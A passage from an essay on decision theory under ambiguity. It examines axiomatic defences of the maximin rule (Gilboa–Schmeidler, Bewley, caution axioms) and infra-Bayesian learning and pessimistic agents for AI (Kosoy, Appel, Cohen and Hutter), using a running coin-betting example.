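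Certainty independence implies that multiplying all the utilities by a positive number k multiplies the sure equivalent by k, and that adding a constant c to every utility adds c to it:

I(k·x) = k·I(x) and I(x + c) = I(x) + c

Uncertainty aversion supplies an inequality:

I(x + y) ≥ I(x) + I(y)

In the coin example, the two bets together are worth 10 cents, which is more than −12.

These properties make I a concave function, one whose graph bends downwards. At any point on such a graph we can place a flat surface that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Monotonicity and the rule for adding constants ensure that the surface is the expected utility under some probability distribution. So for every option x there is a distribution P that values x correctly and never undervalues another option:

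E_P[x] = I(x), and E_P[y] ≥ I(y) for every y

For the heads bet, this distribution gives heads a probability of 0.4. Under it, the heads bet has an expected value of −6 cents, matching the agent's valuation, but the tails bet has an expected value of 16 cents, far more than the agent's −6. For the tails bet, the distribution gives heads a probability of 0.6.

Gilboa and Schmeidler collect the distributions for all the options into one set. No distribution in the set undervalues any option, and for each option at least one gives the correct value, so the correct value is always the lowest. If the agent disliked mixtures instead, no distribution would overvalue any option, and the correct value would be the highest. The minimum comes from the uncertainty aversion axiom, since a Hurwicz agent can satisfy the other five axioms with any weight on the worst case. The theorem states precisely what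 a maximin agent is committed to, but it assumes that the agent likes hedges.

### Bewley's alternative

The other disputable premise is that the agent can rank any two options. Schmeidler called this "the most restrictive and demanding assumption" when commenting on one of his own axiom systems, as Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024) report in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*. The economist Truman Bewley drops the premise in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), which presents a theory he first circulated in 1986. He keeps the full independence axiom and the other usual conditions, and proves that such an agent has a credal set and prefers one option to another exactly when the first has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

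This unanimity rule leaves the heads bet and declining unranked. The agent is not indifferent between them either. If it were, adding 1 cent to the bet would make it better than declining, but the improved bet's expected value ranges from −5 to +17 cents, so the two remain unranked.

Unanimity alone doesn't determine what an agent should do when it can't rank its options, so Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, which is that the agent stays with the status quo unless it prefers the alternative. He uses this to explain why people so rarely bet with each other. Two managers may disagree about which investment their firm should make. On the Bayesian account, they have different probabilities and should be glad to bet on the outcome. Morris explained their reluctance by the suspicion that the other person knows more, but Bewley finds this hard to reconcile with people's fondness for their own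 decisions. On his account, they bet only if one person's lowest probability for an event is above the other's highest. If one thinks the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other thinks it is between 0.5 and 0.7, they do not bet because the ranges overlap.

Like a maximin agent, an agent with inertia refuses either coin bet alone but accepts both together. The two agents behave differently once they own something.

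| Situation | Maximin agent | Bewley's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owns nothing, may buy the heads bet | Refuses | Refuses |
| Owns nothing, may buy both bets together | Buys | Buys |
| Owns the heads bet, may add the tails bet | Buys | Refuses |
| Owns the heads bet, may return it for a full refund | Returns it | Keeps it |

The maximin agent judges a decision by the worst case for everything it would own afterward. Once it owns the heads bet, its worst case is a low chance of heads, so it evaluates small trades much as a Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 0.4 would. Bewley's agent compares the trade with doing nothing. Adding the tails bet would lower its expected gain from 16 to 10 cents if the chance of heads is 0.6, so it does not prefer to add the bet.

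Bewley considers whether a trader could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose the agent owns the ticket that pays $1.10 on heads, which is worth between 44 and 66 cents. It might arbitrarily agree to sell the ticket for 50 cents and later buy it back for 55, losing 5 cents for certain. Inertia prevents this, because the agent would keep the ticket unless it preferred the 50 cents, and it does not.

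Inertia prevents such losses, but Bewley does not claim that rationality requires inertia. He calls a person rational if they use reason and all available information to further their own interests, and says that inertia is "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality". An agent could equally well pick any option that no other option beats. The status quo is also hard to define for someone who could plan a whole life in advance, and Bewley offers several versions. In one, an alternative counts as new if the agent had given its appearance a probability of zero. In another, certain foreseen opportunities count as new, and the agent's lifetime plan uses such an opportunity only if every plan that doesn't use it would be worse. In a looser version, people who can't plan for everything revise their rough plans only when they judge that an improvement requires it.

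An agent can also keep completeness and give up transitivity. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) contrasts Bewley's preferences with "justifiable" ones, under which the agent likes an option at least as much as another if at least one distribution in its set supports this. It also studies preferences that lie between these and a still weaker kind, which may be neither complete nor transitive. With justifiable preferences, the agent treats the heads bet as equal to declining, and declining as equal to the heads bet at a price 5 cents higher, but it prefers the heads bet at the lower price to the same bet at the higher price.

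### From unanimity to maximin

Someone who has to act may want a complete and transitive ranking that still respects the unanimous judgements. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) shows how to get from such a ranking to maximin. It gives the agent two preference relations. A preference is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong. The objective relation may be incomplete, but the subjective one must rank every pair of options.

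The objective relation satisfies the full independence axiom and follows unanimity over a credal set C. The subjective relation satisfies completeness and certainty independence, along with the usual conditions. Two axioms connect the relations, both of which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues later used in their theory of misspecification. Under consistency, the subjective relation follows the objective one wherever the latter ranks two options. Under caution, the agent likes a sure option at least as much as an uncertain one, unless the uncertain one is objectively at least as good.

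Gilboa and colleagues prove from these premises that the subjective relation is maximin expected utility over the same set C. They don't assume uncertainty aversion, because it follows from these premises.

The heads bet shows how caution has this effect. An agent comparing the bet with a certain loss of 5 cents can't prove that the bet is at least as good, because the bet is worse if the chance of heads is 0.4. Caution therefore requires the agent to like the certain loss at least as much as the bet. The same holds for any sure amount above −6 cents. For −6 cents or less, the bet is at least as good under every distribution, so consistency requires the agent to like the bet at least as much. If the agent's preferences are also continuous, the bet must be worth exactly −6 cents to it.

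A slightly stronger axiom, default to certainty, simplifies the theorem further. It requires the agent to strictly prefer the sure option whenever it can't prove that the uncertain one is at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues then need to assume only that the subjective relation is complete, transitive and continuous, and certainty independence follows.

### Is caution a norm of reason?

This argument comes closer to an entailment than the earlier theorem, because its premise is about justification rather than a preference for mixtures. One can defend caution as a rule about the burden of proof. Recommending an uncertain option requires probabilities that support it, while recommending a sure one doesn't. If the evidence supports only a set of probabilities, some of which count against the uncertain option, its supporter has no answer to a critic who points this out. The argument has force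 for people who must answer to others, such as Iskandar's regulator or a trustee.

However, the critic's argument also works in the other direction. The agent can't prove that the heads bet is at least as good as a certain loss of 5 cents, but it also can't prove that the certain loss is at least as good as the bet, because the bet has an expected gain of 16 cents if the chance of heads is 0.6. Caution requires the agent to pay 5 cents to avoid the bet, so it requires a choice that the agent can't justify to others.

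Gilboa and colleagues find consistency the more compelling of their two connecting axioms. They regard it as essential to their interpretation, since an agent with a proof should not also be open to a proof of the opposite. They call the other axiom, caution, "a much more demanding assumption" and say it implies that the agent is rather averse to ambiguity.

An agent can follow the opposite of caution and still satisfy consistency. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020), which studies agents who can only set bounds on the value of complicated options, replaces caution with a condition called Abandon. For the coin, Abandon requires the agent to take the uncertain option whenever it can't prove that the sure one is at least as good. Such an agent prefers the heads bet to any sure gain below 16 cents, so it values the bet at its best case. The paper calls these preferences Reckless.

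Other completions lie between the two. In *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021), the agent follows unanimity for judgements it considers uncontroversial and the Hurwicz rule when it is forced to choose, with the same credal set for both. Bardier and colleagues start from a different incomplete relation, which ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good in both its worst and its best case. Completing that relation also leads to the Hurwicz rule. The weight on the worst case, which can be anything from 0 to 1, is an additional feature of the agent, and the credal set does not determine what it should be.

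An agent could also complete its preferences by satisfying the full independence axiom. It would then choose by a single prior from C, like a Bayesian. Gilboa and colleagues think independence is less convincing for subjective preferences than for objective ones. They imagine a person who treats two opposite bets as equal because the information is symmetrical. This person can still reasonably value a mixture of the bets more than either bet, because the mixture removes the uncertainty. I think this is a good reason to permit hedging, but it doesn't show that a person who is indifferent between the mixture and either bet has made a mistake.

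*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) proposes that the rational response to a credal set is to look for robust choices, which differs from being averse to ambiguity. Nehring imagines Blaise, who must choose between a secular life and one of many religions whose gods punish followers of the others. Given the payoffs, following a religion is better than a secular life only if its god exists with a probability above 5 per cent. The evidence is the same for every god. If there are more than 20 gods, Blaise can't give each one a probability above 5 per cent, so he has no consistent grounds for choosing any of them and lives a secular life.

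This reasoning does not support the pessimist in the coin case. The heads bet is worth taking if the chance of heads is above 5/11, and the tails bet is worth taking if it is below 6/11. A probability of 0.5 meets both conditions. If the prize were only 98 cents, the chance of heads would have to be above 0.51 for the heads bet and below 0.49 for the tails bet. No single probability would then support both, and an agent with symmetrical evidence would have a reason to decline. A maximin agent who is free to choose one bet declines with either prize.

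Blaise's argument depends on which options are available, because it compares one religion with the others. If only one religion were available, the symmetry would no longer count against it. Nehring accepts that robust choices vary with the options, although many theorists think a rational agent should have one ranking for every set of options. He finds that if one insists on such a ranking and gives up independence, the result is a version of maximin, which he calls a "semi-rational" response to ambiguity. On this view, maximin's pessimism results partly from demanding a fixed ranking where the evidence doesn't support one.

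For most agents, then, caution looks like pessimism stated as a rule about the burden of proof. It supports the worst-case rule only for someone who already accepts that this burden falls on uncertain options. Some official roles require people to accept that, but having imprecise beliefs does not.

### Is the credal set a belief?

These theorems do not specify what the credal set represents. In the Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem, it is whatever set makes the maximin formula fit the agent's preferences. Gilboa and colleagues warn that it need not match the distributions the agent was given, or any set the agent has in mind.

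The coin shows how far the set can depend on the formula. For any bet on heads and tails, a Hurwicz agent with chances from 0.4 to 0.6 and a weight λ of at least 1/2 makes the same evaluation as a maximin agent whose chances run from

0.5 − 0.1·(2λ − 1) to 0.5 + 0.1·(2λ − 1)

With λ at 0.7, this range is 0.46 to 0.54. An observer who sees the agent buy the heads bet might conclude either that it has fairly precise beliefs and is very cautious, or that it has less precise beliefs and is moderately cautious. The observer can't tell these explanations apart from bets on a single coin. Choices in problems with more states are sometimes enough to do so, but only if the observer already knows which family of rules the agent follows.

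The theorem that uses caution improves on this, because it connects the set to the judgements that the agent thinks it can justify to others. We could ask the agent for those judgements before looking at any of its forced choices. If C represents the evidence, the agent's aversion to ambiguity comes from caution alone. But the evidence doesn't determine C without further decisions. Gilboa and colleagues compare these decisions to a scientist's choice of significance level, and say that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective.

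People who find maximin too extreme may also apply it to a smaller set of probabilities. If a maximin agent satisfies consistency but not caution, the set it uses to make choices lies inside the set that represents its objective judgements. For example, an agent that can prove only that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 might choose by the worst case between 0.46 and 0.54, and so buy the heads bet. As in Hill's urn example, the smaller set could reflect a further belief or a greater tolerance for uncertainty.

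One defense of the first interpretation is that a Bayesian's probabilities also go beyond the evidence, and nobody concludes that they are tastes. Hill asks why an agent with imprecise beliefs should be limited to what its information strictly establishes. That is a fair reply to the claim that the smaller set must be a taste, but it doesn't show which interpretation is correct. Hill also reports a theorem, which he credits to Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci, that links greater aversion to a larger set. This suggests that in practice the set may reflect both belief and taste.

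The answer matters when the agent learns something. Suppose its probability interval for a coin landing heads runs from 0.4 to 0.6, partly because it has seen few tosses and partly because it dislikes uncertainty. Further tosses give it a reason to reduce the first part, but no reason to dislike uncertainty less. A rule for updating the interval would have to treat the two parts differently, and Hill notes that work on updating sets of probabilities has not yet dealt with this problem.

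## Does learning in a world too complex to model favour a worst-case rule?

The mathematicians Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel defend the worst-case rule by pointing to what an agent can learn to achieve with it. They consider an agent that acts many times and sees the results, but could never describe its world completely. Such an agent can't expect to find the true distribution, however long it learns, but it may still learn enough to guarantee a certain level of reward.

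### An agent smaller than its world

Many guarantees for Bayesian learning require the true environment to be one of the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realizability. Lanzani's agent kept losing money on a coin because both its models were wrong, but it could have added the correct one. Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesianism, is for agents that can't fix their hypotheses this way. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes them as agents that do not or cannot consider the true environment possible when they start learning.

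In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains why an agent may have no hypothesis that fully describes its environment. An agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler to compute than the agent. If the environment contains the agent, or other agents just as complex, none of these hypotheses can describe it fully. Self-prediction also leads to a paradox, because an agent that receives a prediction of its own action could do the opposite.

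A similar problem arises when agents learn about each other. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) imagine Alice and Bob playing a game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. A strategy that does well against every member of the class may not belong to the class itself. For example, suppose each expects the other to follow a fixed sequence of moves. To do well against every such sequence, a player has to respond to the other's moves, which means not following a fixed sequence. So if both learn well, both of their assumptions are wrong.

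### Hypotheses with gaps

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set that describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, who may react to what it did earlier.

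In Kosoy's simplest example, an agent faces an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Every second bit is 0, and the others follow no rule the agent could compute. The agent can bet on each bit, gaining 1 for a correct guess and losing 1 for a wrong one, or stay out. Its hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which every second bit is certain to be 0. A maximin agent that has learned this hypothesis bets on those bits and stays out of the rest, so it gains an average of ½ per bit whatever the other bits are.

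A Bayesian could average over the same set, but the result would be a single distribution that also assigns probabilities to the other bits. Kosoy says Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the whole world is simple to compute, because they consider only hypotheses that are. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes only that the world has some simple properties it can exploit.

A Bayesian has a good reply in this example, which is to include the hypothesis that the other bits are fair coin tosses. Suppose an opponent foresees the Bayesian's guesses and always sets those bits to the opposite. The fair-toss hypothesis then predicts the bits better than the Bayesian's average prediction across all hypotheses does, so it gains probability and the average moves towards one half. If each bet carries a small fee, the Bayesian eventually stops making the losing ones.

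Fair tosses are a safe way to fill this gap because they are the least favourable distribution for these bets. With other payoffs, a different distribution would be safe, just as a larger prize for tails changed the least favourable prior for the coin. A Bayesian who wants to fill every gap safely must therefore choose beliefs to suit the bets.

### A prior over credal sets

The agent also has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses. Let ζ(h) be the probability of hypothesis h and C_h its credal set. The agent values an option by

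V(a) = Σ ζ(h)·[ min over P in C_h of E_P[u(a)] ]

So it averages across hypotheses like a Bayesian and takes the worst case within each one. For the coin, suppose the agent gives probability w to the hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise thinks the chance is exactly 0.5. The heads bet is then worth 5 − 11w cents. It is worth the same to a Bayesian who thinks that, with probability w, an adversary will choose a coin from that range after the bet is made. The hypotheses can also be combined into one credal set, which contains every average, weighted by the prior, of one distribution from each hypothesis. Here, the chance of heads in the combined set runs from 0.5 − 0.1w to 0.5 + 0.1w.

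Defenders of infra-Bayesianism appeal to the prior when critics object that the agent plans for the worst conceivable case. A person could have a stroke in the next few seconds, and an agent that considered every conceivable distribution would have to plan as if this were certain. But an infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and it will learn from experience to rely on that hypothesis. On this view, the agent assumes the worst only about things it can't learn.

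The prior also helps answer the objection that very wide credal sets leave an agent unable to choose. A hypothesis that rules nothing out gives every option the same worst-case value, so the agent's other hypotheses determine the ranking.

I think this answers the charge well, but it doesn't explain why the agent should take the minimum within each hypothesis. An optimist could learn the same limit on strokes and assume the best about whatever remained open.

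### What a learner can guarantee

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies credal sets to the multi-armed bandit, a standard learning problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the result. In Kosoy's version, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. Each time the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm. The adversary's choice can depend on everything the agent has done so far.

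For a given hypothesis, let V be the highest average reward per round that any arm guarantees, and let V\* be its value for the true hypothesis. Over T rounds, the agent's regret is

R = T·V\* − expected total reward

An agent does well by this standard if it learns to earn what it could have guaranteed had it known the true hypothesis from the start, even if it can't predict the adversary. For a class of problems in which linear equations describe each hypothesis, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret need grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, T. Playing a hundred times as many rounds then increases regret about tenfold, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

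Suppose the agent can bet on the coin in every round and has two hypotheses. One allows any chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.6, so the agent can guarantee no more than 0, by declining the bet. The other allows chances from 0.55 to 0.65, so betting on heads guarantees an average of 10.5 cents per round. If the chance is 0.58 in every round, both hypotheses are true, and an agent with low regret for both must earn about 10.5 cents per round or more. Appel and Kosoy point out that such an agent benefits from a friendly environment by earning about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

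However, the benefit depends on the list of hypotheses. If the only hypothesis were the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, an agent that declined every bet would have no regret, even though the heads bet gains 13.8 cents on average when the chance of heads is 0.58.

The learner that Kosoy and Pathak designed for linear problems assumes the worst within a hypothesis, but acts on favourable guesses about which hypothesis is true. It keeps a deliberately small set of the average outcomes it thinks each arm could have, and picks the arm with the best worst case over that set. Because the set may leave out bad outcomes, the estimated worst case tends to be too favourable. If the arm does as well as estimated, the learner earns the reward it expected. If the results fall outside the set, the learner enlarges the set.

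An agent can also achieve a worst-case guarantee without using a worst-case decision rule. The bandit algorithm Exp3 is designed to do almost as well as the best single arm would have done, without any assumptions about how the environment sets the rewards. Kosoy and Pathak note that with finitely many arms it also has low regret by Kosoy's definition. In the coin example, it would learn to take the heads bet and earn nearly 13.8 cents per round, with no hypothesis about the coin.

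In more complicated problems, the best single policy in hindsight can be impossible to match. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems, each with several steps per episode, in which an agent's regret relative to that policy grows exponentially with the number of steps. The agent can still keep its regret low relative to the maximin value. This is a real advantage, though partly because the maximin value is a lower standard.

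The theory is meant for agents with limited computing power, so learning must also be computationally feasible. Appel and Kosoy's algorithms do not address this. Kosoy and Pathak found a learner whose computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. One such change is making the possible outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. In most of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even if the agent already knows the true hypothesis. An agent without enough computing power to model its world may therefore be unable to find the maximin choice either.

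### One formula for many goals

Kosoy gives three arguments for using maximin in a theory of learning. The broadest is that it can express almost any standard of performance. Suppose the agent wants its expected utility under each distribution P to reach some target, f(P). It can then choose the option that attains

max over a of [ min over P in C of { E_P[u(a)] − f(P) } ]

If the target is the same for every distribution, the formula is maximin expected utility. If the target is the best expected utility available under P, the formula becomes minimax regret. The target could also be the performance of an existing policy that the agent wants to match. The table applies three targets to the coin, with chances from 0.4 to 0.6 and a free choice of one bet. The values are in cents.

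| Target | Heads bet | Tails bet | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | −6 | 0 | Decline |
| The best option's value at each chance | −22 | −22 | −16 | Decline |
| The heads bet's value at each chance | 0 | −22 | −16 | Heads bet |

The last row shows how little the formula rules out. With a suitable target, it can recommend a bet that the ordinary maximin rule rejects. Kosoy accepts that this generality is both a strength and a drawback. She sees maximin as a language for stating goals, and expects the useful constraints to come from finding out which hypotheses an agent can learn with reasonable resources.

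The formula still suits some goals better than others, because it requires the agent to come as close as possible to the target under every distribution in the set. An agent that wanted to reach its target on average would average over the distributions using a prior instead of taking the minimum. The formula uses the minimum because the agent is assumed to want a guarantee that covers every case, so this argument can't show that the agent ought to want one.

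### Turning a Hurwicz agent into a pessimist

Kosoy's next argument concerns the Hurwicz rule, which puts a weight of λ on an option's worst case and the rest on its best case. She shows that one can always describe the choice of a Hurwicz agent as a maximin choice with a different credal set. Take the option the agent chooses, and let P⁺ be the distribution in C under which that option does best. Then move every distribution in C part of the way towards P⁺:

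C′ = { λ·P + (1 − λ)·P⁺ : P in C }

For any option a, the lowest expected utility over C′ is

λ·[ min over P in C of E_P[u(a)] ] + (1 − λ)·E_P⁺[u(a)]

An option's worst case over C′ is never more than its Hurwicz score, because P⁺ can't be better for the option than its own best case. For the chosen option, the worst case over C′ equals the Hurwicz score. Since the chosen option has the highest Hurwicz score, it also has the highest worst case over C′.

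Suppose the agent can take either coin bet or decline both, and weights the best and worst cases equally. Each bet scores ½·(−6) + ½·16 = 5 cents, and declining scores 0. If the agent picks the heads bet, P⁺ gives heads a probability of 0.6, and the interval for heads narrows from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.6. The lowest value is now +5 cents for the heads bet, −6 for the tails bet and 0 for declining, so a maximin agent bets on heads.

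But the original agent liked both bets equally. If it had picked tails, the new interval would have run from 0.4 to 0.5. Nothing about the coin favours either interval. The choice of bet determines which one to use, so the interval can't be the agent's reason for the choice.

If λ is at least ½, shrinking the interval equally from both ends avoids this choice and works for every bet on the coin. Kosoy's construction works for any λ and any number of states, but the set may have to change whenever the options change.

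Kosoy offers this to show that someone who already accepts the Hurwicz rule doesn't need a separate theory, not as a reason to adopt the rule. She adds that the change in the credal set can be small in one respect. Many theories of learning use a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions. The altered prior is still a simplicity prior if the utility function also has a short description and λ is not too small.

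The construction lets maximin imitate the optimist's choices, but the optimist's rule can't imitate all of maximin's. A maximin agent that may take one of the coin bets declines both. No credal set would make an optimist do the same, because at every chance of heads at least one of the bets has an expected gain of 5 cents or more. This supports using maximin as a general formula. However, maximin matches only the optimist's choices, and an agent that bets on heads because it gives equal weight to the best case is not a pessimist.

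### Which rules can an agent learn to satisfy?

Kosoy's most original argument is that many alternatives to maximin would set the agent a goal it couldn't learn to reach. Suppose a decision rule gives each policy a score under each hypothesis, and the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. The agent also discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step it has to wait. A set of hypotheses is learnable under the rule if there is one policy for each γ such that, for every hypothesis in the set,

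(highest possible score) − (the policy's score) → 0 as γ → 1

In other words, a patient enough agent does almost as well, by its own standard, as it would if it knew the true hypothesis. This table lists the cases Kosoy describes.

| Rule | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | Yes, for example in finite worlds where the agent can always get from any state to any other |
| Hurwicz rule, with any λ from 0 to 1 | Yes |
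| Any rule whose score never falls when the credal set grows, such as maximax | Apparently yes |
| The sum of the worst cases for two different rewards | Not in general |
| A worst case plus a score that never falls when the set grows | Not in general, although the Hurwicz rule is an exception |

Learning can go wrong when a policy's score is the sum of two worst cases. Suppose a delivery company adds a policy's lowest expected profit to its lowest expected safety rating. Bad weather might give the lowest profit, and careless drivers the lowest safety rating. Even if a learner ensures a good total of profit and safety in each situation, the score could still be poor, because it combines the profit in bad weather with the safety rating under careless drivers. This problem can't arise with a single worst case, because a policy that does well against every possible behaviour of the world also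 does well against the worst one.

Kosoy leaves open whether any rules are learnable besides the Hurwicz family and those whose scores never fall when the set grows. She considers the second group uninteresting because an agent using such a rule can treat the world as if it were cooperating. If no other rules are learnable, she thinks that would be a new kind of justification for maximin, since the theorems that derive decision rules from axioms have not used learnability as a condition.

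Such a result would rule out some odd rules, but it wouldn't favour pessimism. The Hurwicz rule is learnable at every λ, so an agent that weights the best and worst cases equally passes the test as well as a maximin agent does, and so does an extreme optimist. In the coin example, the maximin agent declines the bet and the other two accept it, and learnability gives no reason to prefer either choice. Every Hurwicz choice is also a maximin choice with another credal set, but this only changes how we describe the two agents that bet.

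It is also unclear why a rational agent must have a learnable goal. A designer has good reason to want one, because the agent could otherwise fall far short of its goal however long it learned. But people can reasonably want things that no method of learning is sure to deliver. The case for learnability is therefore best understood as an argument to designers about performance. They can use learnability to identify which goals an agent can be sure of approaching, but they still have to decide how much the worst case matters.

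### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent can average hypotheses using a prior or take their worst case, and it has its own rule for updating them. When given a single ordinary prior over two-armed bandits, it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

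In one test of worst-case choice, the agent knew only that the chance of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The chances could change every round, and past results didn't reveal how. The infra-Bayesian agent always picked the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. This policy can earn up to 0.3 less per round on average than picking the better arm, while always picking the first arm can earn up to 0.5 less.

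Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme pair of chances, so some picked the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, because its average chance is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the first. The test shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, but not that a sensible prior leads to a worse choice.

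Another test used two arms with reward chances of 0.3 and 0.7, in an order the agent didn't know. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm with the higher chance of reward could also produce a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used an ordinary prior for the order of the arms and the worst case for whether the world was safe, while the Bayesian agents used a prior for both. The table shows the results for agents that always took the option they valued most.

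| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with an accurate prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Aryal and colleagues also tried Bayesian agents that use Thompson sampling: they pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and act as if it were true. With the wrong prior, these agents still had a median regret of 595.2.

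When most worlds were safe, caution led to high regret, with a median of 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a regret of 0.4 each time an agent picked the worse arm in a safe world. If so, that median would mean the infra-Bayesian agent picked the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100.

The regrets also fit a catastrophe chance of 1 in 100 for each pull of the trapped arm. In a risky world, that arm would then have an average reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's. Suppose a Bayesian knows which arm usually pays more and ignores what it might learn by trying it. It should avoid that arm if its probability of a risky world, q, satisfies

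9.6·q > 0.4·(1 − q)

This holds for any q above 4 per cent, so a Bayesian that was undecided about whether the world was safe would also be cautious. The Bayesian that failed had started out 99 per cent confident that the world was safe. Its hypotheses included both kinds of world, so the experiment tested the effect of a bad prior rather than of a world too complex to model.

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. The agent made the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy they tried. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to be pessimistic about, and the result doesn't bear on the worst-case rule.

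The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses, finitely many outcomes, and problems in which one round doesn't affect the next. Aryal and colleagues also say that their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Under such a bound, an agent can keep losing the same amount per round indefinitely, so the implementation does not yet have the kind of guarantee that Kosoy and Appel prove.

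### Pessimism about irreversible mistakes

Kosoy's learnability results generally assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes, as it can when every state is reachable from every other. Without an assumption like this, an agent could permanently ruin its prospects by trying an action to see what happens. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes a worst-case rule for avoiding such actions.

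Their agent has an ordinary prior over models of the world, each a single complete description, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It ranks the models by current probability and keeps them in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fixed number β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the models it kept.

For example, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.94 to the coin having a 0.6 chance of heads and 0.06 to it having a 0.4 chance. If β is 0.9, the agent keeps only the more probable model and values the heads bet at +16 cents. If β is 0.95, it keeps both models and values the bet at −6 cents.

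Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action.

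Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that the designers can set β high enough to make it as likely as they want that the agent will never be the first to cause a given event, provided the event belongs to a class that they fixed in advance by its complexity. The mentor might still cause the event.

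These proofs assume realizability, meaning that the agent's list of models includes the true one. This assumption can seem harmless if the agent considers every model that a computer could approximate, as Cohen and Hutter allow, but no real agent could calculate the resulting probabilities. A shorter list might leave out the true model. Infra-Bayesianism uses similar formulas to solve a different problem. Its agents don't need a complete true model, but they usually need a world in which mistakes are reversible.

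Cohen and Hutter give designers a better reason for pessimism than learnability does. An ordinary Bayesian would avoid every disaster that its designers could list and assign a very low utility. The safety result also covers disasters that nobody knows how to describe. But Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the minimum over a set of models because its designers want to discourage novelty. An earlier agent by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, which inspired the design, takes the maximum to encourage exploration. The choice between them depends on whether a missed discovery or a new kind of accident would be worse.

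## Does a worst-case rule stay consistent when information arrives?

Kosoy and Appel's guarantees apply to policies, which are plans for what to do after every possible observation. A Bayesian will do the same thing whether it chooses a policy at the start or decides one step at a time, but a maximin agent may act differently in the two cases. An example with one extra coin toss shows this.

### A toss the agent would rather not see

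Suppose the first coin's chance of landing heads is again between 0.4 and 0.6. A bookmaker will sell the heads bet if a second coin, which the agent knows is fair, lands heads, and the tails bet if it lands tails. Before the second coin is tossed, the agent can choose among four plans. The values are in cents.

| Plan | Expected value at 0.4 | At 0.6 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whichever bet comes up | +5 | +5 | +5 |
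| Accept only the heads bet | −3 | +8 | −3 |
| Accept only the tails bet | +8 | −3 | −3 |
| Decline either bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that must answer before seeing the toss accepts whichever bet comes up, because the two bets hedge each other. If it sees the toss first, it faces a single bet whose lowest expected value is −6 cents, so it refuses and gets nothing. An agent that foresees this would pay almost 5 cents to answer without looking, even though the toss reveals nothing about the coin it is betting on.

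The same thing can happen with any plan. Suppose every distribution in the credal set C gives a result y the same probability, μ(y). Then

min over P in C of E_P[u(a)] ≥ Σ μ(y)·[ min over P in C of E_P[u(a) | y] ]

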